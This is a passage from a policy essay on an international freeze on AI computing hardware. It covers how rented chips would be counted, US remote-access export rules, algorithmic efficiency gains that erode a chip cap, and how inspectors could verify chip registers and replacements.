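The user rule has to count idle chips toward someone's total. Otherwise A could switch off 50,000 of its own chips and rent 50,000 from B, and B could buy 50,000 more for itself. Each firm would be using 100,000 chips, but together they would own 250,000.

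#### When the host is outside the freeze

If B is in a country that hasn't joined the freeze, B has no ceiling. Under the host rule, A's count is still 100,000 and A complies. B can buy 50,000 new chips to replace the ones it rents out, then another 50,000 to rent to A, and no declared total changes. Under the user rule and the double rule, A's count is 150,000, which is 50,000 over its ceiling. But inspectors can't visit B's data centre, so they would have to find the rental in A's contracts, payments and network traffic.

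The user rule fails in the opposite case. If A rents 50,000 of its own chips to a company outside the freeze, its count falls to 50,000 and it may install 50,000 more. A's buildings then hold 150,000 chips. If A's government cancelled the lease to attempt a breakout, A could use them all the next day.

A sale can defeat the host rule in much the same way. If A sells its 100,000 chips to an outsider and leases them back without moving them, its count as a host drops to zero and it may buy another 100,000, although nothing in the building has changed. To prevent this, the allowance should go with the chips when they are sold.

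I would therefore use two separate ceilings and never add them together. The host ceiling would cover every chip in the freeze and keep the total stock constant. The user ceiling would apply only to large developers and would include chips they rent. For a company such as OpenAI, which owns few of the chips it uses, only the user ceiling would matter much. A developer could still rent more chips if it rented out as many of its own, since its total would not grow.

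### Leases, bursts and resale

A lease that reserves 50,000 chips for five years gives A almost everything that ownership would. All 50,000 should count toward the user ceiling from the first day, even if A leaves some idle, because nobody else can use them.

Short rentals are harder to count. If A rents the 50,000 chips for one week, a count on any other day of the year will miss them. A treaty could instead measure use over time:

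chip-hours = number of chips × hours

average chips used = chip-hours ÷ hours in the period

The week's rental comes to 8.4 million chip-hours. Averaged over a year, that is only 959 chips, less than 1 per cent of A's ceiling. But 50,000 H100s running for a week at 40 per cent of their rated speed do about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 12 times the limit on training runs in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

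An annual allowance of chip-hours would permit much larger bursts. A developer that owned no chips but had A's ceiling could use up a year's allowance in one week on 5.2 million rented chips, about a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025, though it probably couldn't find that many to rent. A monthly allowance combined with a limit on the computing capacity in use at any moment would work better. Both should be measured in H100-equivalents rather than chips.

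Like a limit on training runs, a cap on chip-hours restricts the total amount of computation rather than its rate. At full rated speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. Unlike a limit on training runs, a chip-hour cap lets an inspector check compliance from billing records, without knowing whether the customer was training a model or serving users.

The records may name the wrong customer, though. B might rent the chips to C, which rents them to A. A treaty should count the chips against the host and the final user, and against C only if C runs programs of its own on them. If C were always counted, the same chips would appear in the user accounts of both C and A. Hiring somebody else to train a model should also count as use, or A could avoid being counted by paying C to do the training and send A the finished weights.

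A could also split the 50,000 chips into 100 rentals of 500 under different company names. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute noted that if a developer could spread a job over about ten clusters, regulators might have to set their reporting threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to look for linked accounts by comparing payment details, identities and login times. This would increase surveillance of researchers and start-ups who have done nothing wrong. However, some members replied that ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less computing than frontier training, so a well-chosen threshold could still exempt most customers.

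### Remote access in American law

American export law used to resemble the host rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's old advice that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

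The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have changed this. It set up a worldwide licensing system with a small annual allowance for each customer of 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule counted computing power because chips differ so much. The rule also controlled some model weights, and its restrictions on models would have limited what providers could rent to China. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The formal withdrawal came 18 months later.

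The January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China covers rental through its licence conditions. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must also tell the bureau about any remote users from countries of concern. CNAS considers this unrealistic because a Chinese cloud company would have to report its customers to Washington even when the Communist Party told it not to, and because Chinese law obliges companies to help the military and the security services.

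#### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes much further. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit also covers companies from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five GB200 racks. INF Tech's 32 racks would provide almost seven times the limit.

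The rule counts capacity against the user, and several of its details would suit a freeze. It covers chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre in Malaysia starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a Chinese company, and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents.

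If firm A were Chinese and firm B's data centre were in Malaysia, A's 50,000 H100s would come to about 791 million TPP, 66 times the limit. An older test, which the bureau says has applied since 2023, asks whether a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing. A would use exactly half of B's chips and so would narrowly pass. (Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.)

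If B's data centre were in Ohio, the new rule wouldn't apply, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A freeze would need to cover those chips too. It would also need to count the total each user rents across all sites. The American limit applies to a single data centre or a group of data centres that share work over a network. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of 72 unconnected sites would have 50,400 chips, and no site would be over the limit.

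#### Who has to check the customer

No general American law yet treats remote access as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau treat it as one, and the House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and then issued the November rule without it. A court could therefore find that parts of the rule exceed the bureau's powers.

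Rules on identifying cloud customers are also incomplete. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, but two years later Tang and Tran still wrote that there was no dedicated control regime for cloud services. The November rule instead requires chip suppliers to get evidence of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

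Making suppliers responsible is a clever way to reach foreign data centres, but it depends on those data centres wanting more chips. Under a freeze, a data centre might buy only a few replacements a year, so the threat of losing its supplier would be weaker. The treaty would therefore have to directly oblige cloud companies to identify their large customers.

### The same chips doing different work

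A company can also speed up AI development by moving chips it already has from serving customers to development, without buying or renting more. Suppose company A uses 60,000 of its H100s to serve customers and 40,000 to develop new models. It then raises its prices, loses some customers and moves 40,000 chips from serving to development. It still has 100,000 chips, but its development capacity has doubled. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, estimated at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, would take 1.3 years instead of 2.6.

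This isn't expansion, because the counted stock has not grown. It also wouldn't show up under any of the three accounting rules, since A is both host and user throughout. A freeze might even encourage such moves, because a company that can't buy more chips to get ahead of its rivals can only take them from those serving its customers. But scarce computing power would also raise the price customers pay, so giving up those customers would cost the company more.

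### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed a way to control this split. An AI company would have to devote at least, say, 70 per cent of its computing to external inference (running models for outside customers). Another 25 per cent would go to safety research that the company publishes. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check both shares.

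Auditors would struggle to say which projects are really about safety, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful as well. Under the proposal, they would instead check that the company published all the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share to build a better model would be giving that work to its competitors, and outsiders could spot a flagrant violation.

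For firm A, the two minimums are 70,000 and 25,000 chips, which leaves 5,000 for everything else. If A had been using 40,000 chips to develop models, its unpublished development work would fall by seven-eighths. An Astra-sized run on the remaining 5,000 chips would take about 21 years.

The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming, perhaps with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index plus some private tests, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Lifland and colleagues call their ideas tentative and say they spent most of a week on them. As an alternative to the shares, they suggest that a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

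#### Adding the shares to a freeze

A freeze on the total would still let A switch chips to training. Minimum shares would limit that switch, but without a freeze they would let the total grow, as Dean and Larsen's plan would. With both rules, A would have 5,000 H100-equivalents for unpublished development both this year and next.

The shares would also make a freeze easier on the public. A would have to serve its customers with 70,000 chips instead of 60,000, so people who already depend on AI would be less likely to lose access because a company preferred to use its chips for training. The rule could also take effect with the hardware companies have now, whereas replacing training chips with inference-only ones would take years.

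The main drawback is intrusion, because auditors would have to see what the chips are computing, including trade secrets. An American company might accept an American auditor under American law, but persuading it to admit a Chinese one would be much harder. Lifland and colleagues would start with domestic regulation and extend it abroad if possible. That order seems right for the shares, even if the freeze itself is a treaty from the beginning.

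"External" is also hard to define. A could sell inference cheaply to a friendly start-up that used it to search for better training methods or to create training data for A's next model. On paper, the start-up would be an outside customer. Auditors would need to examine ownership and side contracts, much as under the November export rule, and might have to ask the largest customers what they used the inference for.

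Having to publish would not deter every company. One that already gives its models away loses little by publishing better ones, so it could use the 25 per cent for ordinary development. The published work would also reach China, which weakens one argument for the proposal, that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones by leaving them less to copy or steal. The limited exceptions to publication could cover the most dangerous results, but someone would have to decide which results those are, and the rule was designed to avoid such judgements.

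Despite these problems, I think the shares are worth adding if the freeze is meant to slow the development of new models. Without them, companies could respond to the freeze by training more and serving less. If the aim is only to stop the world's computing power from growing, the shares are unnecessary.

Limits on the share of computing used for training would have to cover all the chips a company uses, including those it rents. If they covered only the chips it owns, company A could serve customers with 70,000 of its own and train on all 50,000 that it rents from company B. Small developers would need an exemption, since a university laboratory, for example, has no customers to serve. Auditors should also check the shares every month, because a company judged on its annual average could train on every chip it has for 18 days and still have used only 5 per cent of the year's chip-hours for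 training.

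## Efficiency gains that need no new hardware

A company can get more out of the chips it has by improving its software, without buying, renting or reassigning any. A hardware freeze doesn't prevent this, because the counted stock stays the same. Within a few years, these gains could far exceed those from all the disputed replacement chips.

### Faster code and fewer operations

Some improvements make the same chips do more operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and programmers can shorten the wait. Raising the example site's share of rated speed from 40 to 50 per cent yields 25 per cent more computing. Using shorter numbers also helps, since an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But chips cannot exceed 100 per cent of their rated speed, so the two gains together could make the site at most five times as productive.

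The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), it reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, which Nvidia made for China with limited bandwidth, and compensated by changing how it divided the work among the chips.

Other improvements reach the same result with fewer operations. A developer might use a better model design, clean up the training text, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions an early distilled model, DistilBERT, that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities while using 3 per cent of its training computation. These gains have no obvious upper limit, although distillation works only if somebody has already trained the larger model.

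Effective compute combines all of this with the hardware:

effective compute = chips × speed per chip × share of rated speed achieved × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is 1 on the baseline date. If it is 3 a year later, the old methods would need three times as many operations as the new ones to produce an equally good model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this has the same effect as owning a larger fleet of chips.

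At 40 per cent of rated speed, the example site runs at 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, estimated earlier at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, would take 10.4 years there. The table shows what happens if the hardware stays frozen while algorithms improve by a factor of 3 or 6 a year.

| Years into the freeze | Effective size at 3 times a year | Time to match Astra | Effective size at 6 times a year | Time to match Astra |
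|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 H100s | 10.4 years | 10,000 H100s | 10.4 years |
| 1 | 30,000 | 3.5 years | 60,000 | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 90,000 | 14 months | 360,000 | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 270,000 | 4.6 months | 2,160,000 | 2.5 weeks |

When the site replaced 500 dead H100s with faster chips, its capacity rose by 7.5 per cent. If better algorithms triple its effective capacity each year, they add that much in 24 days.

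### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models by Anson Ho and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result as a halving of the required computation every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, or between about 1.8 and 6.3 times across the interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly the same range, 2 to 6.

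That analysis covered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and ended in 2023. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and related capability C to training computation F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, since each family used one set of methods. For the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

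The estimate of k rests on only 12 models, and annual gains range from 1 to 50 times across different families. Still, the central result suggests that models could keep improving under a freeze. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that they would have gained about 0.3 even with no increase in training computation. Three years at that rate would cover most of the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

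*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures. It measures how quickly the computing power needed to train a model falls once another model has reached the same capability. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the first model to reach it and the later models that did so with less computing power. The typical line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. Some lines depend on two or three models, and one implies an absurd factor of 30,000 a year. A critic objected that newer models also have more training aimed at the tests. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

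Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. A freeze might therefore slow the leading companies while smaller ones kept closing the gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar pattern in 809 models. Progress shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, a roughly threefold gain each year. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold. But the paper attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to the amount of computation used.

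That last figure is hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' estimate that over half of recent progress would have happened anyway. The choice of models may be one reason. Mertens and colleagues start their comparison with Llama 2 70B, although the stronger GPT-4 was already out, and end with GPT-4.5, which used an enormous amount of computation. This probably exaggerates how much of the progress came from hardware.

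Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the growth rate in the 2024 analysis could be up to nine times too high. Much recent progress has come from the later stages of training, where public data are too thin to measure it.

### Gains that need a larger scale

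All these estimates come from years when developers were also using far more computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether efficiency gains can be separated from that growth in computation. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much extra computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain. Adding others from published work brought the total to less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 analysis implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

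Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the difference comes from methods that work better at larger scale. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 scales. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

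If they are right, part of what looks like progress in algorithms is a by-product of buying chips, and a freeze would stop that part too. But their experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 FLOP is a very long extrapolation. They also tested changes in model design much more thoroughly than changes in data, and Epoch AI suspects that better data drove much of the recent progress.

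Owners could also still benefit from such methods during a freeze by training for longer or taking chips away from customers.

### Whether a shortage of chips slows research

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and AI companies use a large part of their computing power for these experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). A company with a fixed number of chips can hire more researchers, but it can't run more experiments of the same size unless it takes chips from other work.

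*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, which measures how easily researchers can replace computation. A value above 1 means that one can largely replace the other, and a value of 0 means that more of one is useless without more of the other. The estimate is 2.58 when it covers all research computation, so a freeze would do little harm to research. It falls to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when it covers only experiments close to the size of the best models, so a freeze would be a severe obstacle.

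The second version may be too pessimistic for a freeze. Full-size experiments came to need more compute because the best models kept growing. If models stop growing, the same chips can keep running the same number of full-size experiments each year.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware needed to develop each. Half would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer. The example site has 1,250 times as many, so a freeze would leave plenty of hardware for this kind of research. But the count gives a small adjustment the same weight as the transformer. An OpenAI researcher cited by Epoch AI has also observed that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

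A hardware shortage can also change what researchers work on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded to export controls by building models that need less computation and by improving their software. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* expects such effort to be largely wasted, because a shortage pushes people into small adjustments with no lasting value. DeepSeek's success is evidence against this, but DeepSeek could learn from stronger foreign models, whereas in a worldwide freeze no developer would be far ahead of the others.

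*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists other ways around a shortage: predicting large results from small experiments, running experiments with less compute, and finding improvements that don't need experiments. I think progress would slow under a freeze but remain well above zero, perhaps multiplying efficiency by 2 or 3 each year. This is only a guess, because nobody has observed the field while its hardware wasn't growing.

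### Three ways to treat the gains

#### Leave them out of the freeze

Better software doesn't count as expansion, so governments could ignore it. This wouldn't burden ordinary research, and inspectors wouldn't have to measure software gains, but the freeze would restrain AI less each year.

The European Union has long accepted a similar weakness in its limits on fishing fleets. It caps each country's fleet by tonnage and engine power, and under its entry-exit rule a new boat may join only after boats of at least equal capacity have left. But an owner can fit better sonar, satellite navigation or nets without changing the boat's tonnage or engine power. Fisheries scientists call the resulting growth in fishing power technological creep, and most of their estimates put it at around 2 to 4 per cent a year.

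With efficiency gains of 3 per cent a year, a fleet of constant size can catch 34 per cent more after ten years. Algorithms that become 3 times as efficient each year would give the example site the same gain in 14 weeks. The EU can also tolerate creep because it sets annual catch limits for most major fish stocks as well as capping the fleet. A boat with better sonar may fill its quota sooner, but it doesn't get a larger one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on training runs or model capability, alongside the cap on chips.

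#### Lower the ceiling each year

Governments could instead cut the hardware ceiling to cancel the gains:

ceiling after t years = original ceiling ÷ (annual gain)^t

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the example site may keep 3,333 H100s after one year and 370 after three. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, it may keep 46 after three years. Letting chips fail without replacing them would reduce the number far too slowly to meet these limits. If 2 per cent of chips fail each year, a year of failures offsets about one week of algorithmic progress at the slower rate.

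Inspectors could enforce such a ceiling just by counting chips, but setting it would be hard. Using Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 times a year, the site's ceiling after one year could be anywhere from 200 to 5,000 chips. An average rate would also be wrong for most owners. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within a single company, some models are about 40 times as efficient as others. And if every published discovery lowered everyone's ceiling, companies would have reason to keep their discoveries secret, which would make the rate even harder to measure.

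Cutting the number of chips to offset efficiency gains would also hurt people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. If the software for running models became three times as efficient, a company that serves a chatbot might keep all its customers on a third of the chips, but a laboratory that uses its H100s to simulate proteins would lose two thirds of its capacity under the same cut.

Lowering the limit on training runs would be less destructive, because owners could keep their chips for other work. If efficiency triples each year, the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to hold capability constant. The exemption for 16 H100s would shrink to about half a chip, making violations much harder to detect.

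Efficiency gains can weaken a limit on training compute within months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Chinese models released 7.5 months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth as much as the older one, and did better on the tests. The draft's limit would have prohibited the older model but allowed the newer one.

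#### Limit the research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft takes the third route. It restricts work on better methods for creating frontier models, on training spread across many small sites, and on kinds of AI other than machine learning. An international body would class each activity as banned, or as controlled, which means governments would monitor it. The article covers methods that make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, so it might affect a programmer who only wants to make a chatbot cheaper to run.

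This approach doesn't require anyone to measure the annual gain, and it is also meant to prevent sudden jumps in progress, which Scher and colleagues fear could come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. But inspectors would have to judge which research is dangerous, which is harder than counting. For example, a faster way to multiply tables of numbers could help a weather forecaster as much as an AI company.

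Scher and colleagues would enforce the limits through interviews with researchers, whistleblower protections, and a list of approved methods for training runs that remain legal. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and promise exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

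*The Closing Window* expresses less confidence about enforcement. Researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less. American law is also uncertain. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government could block publication.

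The argument for acting early is that ideas can't be taken back. Inspectors can destroy surplus chips, but *The Closing Window* rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. It also concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

For a freeze of two or three years, I would leave software unrestricted and lower the limit on training runs on a schedule agreed in advance, even though the schedule will be wrong. That isn't enough for a ten-year freeze, because even if algorithms only doubled effective compute each year, they would multiply it by about 1,000 over the decade. Governments that want a freeze that long would have to either limit research, despite the drawbacks, or accept that a cap on chips will not stop AI from advancing.

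### Progress stored up during a freeze

Critics of pauses often raise the overhang objection, arguing that a freeze only stores up progress and releases it all at once when it ends. Suppose hardware and algorithms would each have multiplied effective compute by 3 every year. Without a freeze, effective compute would rise by a factor of 9 each year and be 729 times as high after three years. With a hardware freeze, it would be only 27 times as high. If owners then installed all the missing chips within a few months, it would jump from 27 to 729 times its starting level, and society would have months to adjust to changes that would otherwise have taken years.

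The jump could be even sharper if some new methods work well only at large scale. Researchers might find a method during the freeze that seems barely useful on the chips they have, then discover after the freeze ends that it helps a great deal on larger clusters.

One reply is that even this jump only takes AI to the level it would have reached by the same date without a freeze. The freeze makes the final step faster, but it also gives people three years to prepare. That might justify a sudden jump if safety research succeeds in that time, but not if people simply wait.

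A hardware freeze also leaves less progress unused than a ban on training would. Companies can run better algorithms on their existing chips as soon as they find them, so gains from algorithms arrive gradually during the freeze. Under a ban on training that let chip factories keep working, new algorithms and new chips would both accumulate unused.

The missing chips would also take time to make. At the late-2025 pace of about four million H100-equivalents a quarter, chipmakers would need two and a half years to triple a world stock of 20 million. If the freeze had also limited production, they would first have to restore it. This argument is weaker if the treaty allows upgrades, because making the new chips would keep the factories running.

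Negotiators can reduce the danger further by ending the freeze in stages. If the ceiling rose by 50 per cent a year, the example site would need about eight years to reach 27 times its original hardware. A staged end protects against an overhang only if the freeze ends as planned. If the treaty collapses because one country withdraws, its rivals will install chips as fast as they can buy them.

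## Verification: the declared stock, each replacement and hidden chips

Countries will keep to a ceiling on chips only if they can check that their rivals do too. For declared chips, inspectors have to track replacements closely enough to confirm that the capacity entering a site never exceeds the capacity leaving it. They also have to look for undeclared chips, which is much harder.

### One dead chip, from the register to the shredder

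Suppose the owner of the example site keeps 80 of its 10,000 H100s under seal as spares, and one of the other 9,920 fails. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the failed chip is already on a register. Each country must list its chips by type, location, serial number and connections to other chips within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and must submit an updated register at least every 90 days.

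The operator tries the usual resets and then reports the chip dead. Under the draft, the chip still counts as working, so the owner gains nothing from the report alone. An inspector checks the serial number against the register, seals the dead chip in a box and releases a spare from the pool. A technician installs the spare, and the operator records its new position.

The dead chip can be kept in its box until there are enough others to justify taking them to the shredder. Inspectors watch the destruction and issue a certificate, and only then may the owner add a new chip. The owner's government must announce the transfer at least 14 days ahead. The treaty's technical body must approve it, and inspectors may watch the delivery.

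The table follows the count through these steps. Apart from the 14 days' notice, the dates are only illustrative.

| Day | Event | Working | Sealed spares | Dead | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before the failure | 9,920 | 80 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | The chip fails | 9,919 | 80 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 7 | A spare replaces it | 9,920 | 79 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 30 | Inspectors certify its destruction and the owner's government gives notice of a new chip | 9,920 | 79 | 0 | 9,999 |
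| 44 | The new chip joins the pool | 9,920 | 80 | 0 | 10,000 |

The total never exceeds 10,000, even while the spare is running and the dead chip is still in the building, because the baseline included the spares. If the new chip is a faster model, the owner needs enough destruction credits to cover its full capacity.

At a loss rate of 2 per cent a year, the site has about four failures a week, and 80 spares last almost five months. An inspector who came every two weeks would find about eight failed chips each time, a trivial loss for a site this size. A hospital with one server can't wait two weeks, so it might be allowed to break the seal on a spare itself, on camera.

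The draft needs more detail on how to identify dead chips and how to get owners to hand them in. An inspector can't identify a dead chip electronically and has to rely on its label and appearance. Photographs and weights recorded at registration would help with this. Owners also need a reason to hand dead chips in. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

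The third problem is that the register is updated only every 90 days. The example site would lose about 49 chips in that time, so almost 0.5 per cent of an honest owner's register would be wrong by the next update. Operators should record every replacement on the day it happens and use the 90-day report as a summary.

### Iran's spare centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a version of this procedure for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

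Annex I of the deal, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), limited the main plant at Natanz to 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. Iran had to move its surplus machines into a storage hall under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could replace failed or damaged IR-1s with stored ones, one for one, but the IAEA had to confirm the failure before Iran removed a machine.

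Iran could make new IR-1s only if the stock of spares fell to 500 or below. Even then, production could not exceed the average monthly "crash rate" or take the stock above 500. Tying the quota to actual failures means the rule can be agreed before anyone knows the failure rate. At the example site, the same rule would allow about 17 new chips a month if 200 failed in a year.

The 2015 nuclear deal did not explicitly require Iran to destroy failed centrifuges. Instead, for 20 years the IAEA would count and number every rotor tube and bellows, the centrifuge parts that are hardest to make. It would also monitor the machines that produced them. A chip treaty could similarly track high-bandwidth memory, but for finished chips, destruction is simpler than tracking.

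Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* puts the pool of spare centrifuges at Natanz at about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m, so Iran had about twice as many centrifuges in storage as it was allowed to run. The deal also required Iran to dismantle and store the pipework and electrical equipment that had served the spares, so that bringing them back into use would take longer. Chip owners could similarly store spare chips away from servers, power supplies and network switches.

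Even the later limit of 500, about 10 per cent of the working centrifuges, would be too generous for chips. Ten per cent of the world's AI chips is two million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The rule that replacements must be of the same type would also be harder to follow, because chip owners have no comparable stockpile of old models.

Iran also agreed to generous staffing, letting the IAEA designate 130 to 150 inspectors and visit Natanz daily. If 2 per cent of a world stock of 20 million chips failed each year, inspectors would have 400,000 dead chips to certify. Fifty inspectors could do this if each processed 40 chips a day on 200 days a year and owners sent their sealed boxes to a few central depots.

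In January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had put two cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges into monitored storage (IAEA 2016). The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later resumed its expansion. The replacement rule didn't cause the deal to collapse, but storage keeps machines out of use only while their owner wants the deal.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't open every server on every visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that they confirm the presence of a random sample of the registered chips. If a share p of the chips differ from the register, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need:

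n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 1 per cent of chips differ, n is 299. A site with only 10,000 chips needs slightly fewer checks, because the inspector never checks the same chip twice.

| Share of chips that differ | Checks needed in a very large stock | Checks needed at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 294 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| 0.01% (one chip at the site) | 29,956 | 9,500 |

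The size of the stock hardly matters when the discrepancy is a large share of it, so 299 checks would detect a 1 per cent discrepancy as reliably in a whole country as in one building. But 1 per cent of 20 million chips is 200,000, almost enough to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra. Inspectors would need about 6,000 checks to find a discrepancy of 10,000 chips in a world register of 20 million, which is still quite manageable.

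These figures assume that inspectors choose the chips at random, that the operator can't predict the choice, and that nobody moves a chip between the choice and the check. They also assume that checking a wrong chip always reveals it. If it did so only 80 per cent of the time, inspectors would need 373 checks instead of 299.

Checking whole servers instead of individual chips saves little time if the owner may have grouped the wrong chips together. At the example site, 299 random chips would be spread across about 270 of the 1,250 servers, and opening that many would disrupt the owner's work. The inspector could instead choose 38 servers at random and check all eight chips in each, for a total of 304. If the 100 wrong chips are in 100 different servers, the chance of finding one is still about 95 per cent. But if the owner has put them all in 13 servers, it falls to about 33 per cent. To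 restore it to 95 per cent, the inspector would have to open about 256 servers, nearly as many as when sampling individual chips.

A sample drawn from the register can't reveal chips that aren't on it. The operator could show the inspector every listed chip and have another 500 in the next room. Inspectors therefore need a second sample, for which they pick slots in the building's racks and look for the register entry that matches the chip in each one.

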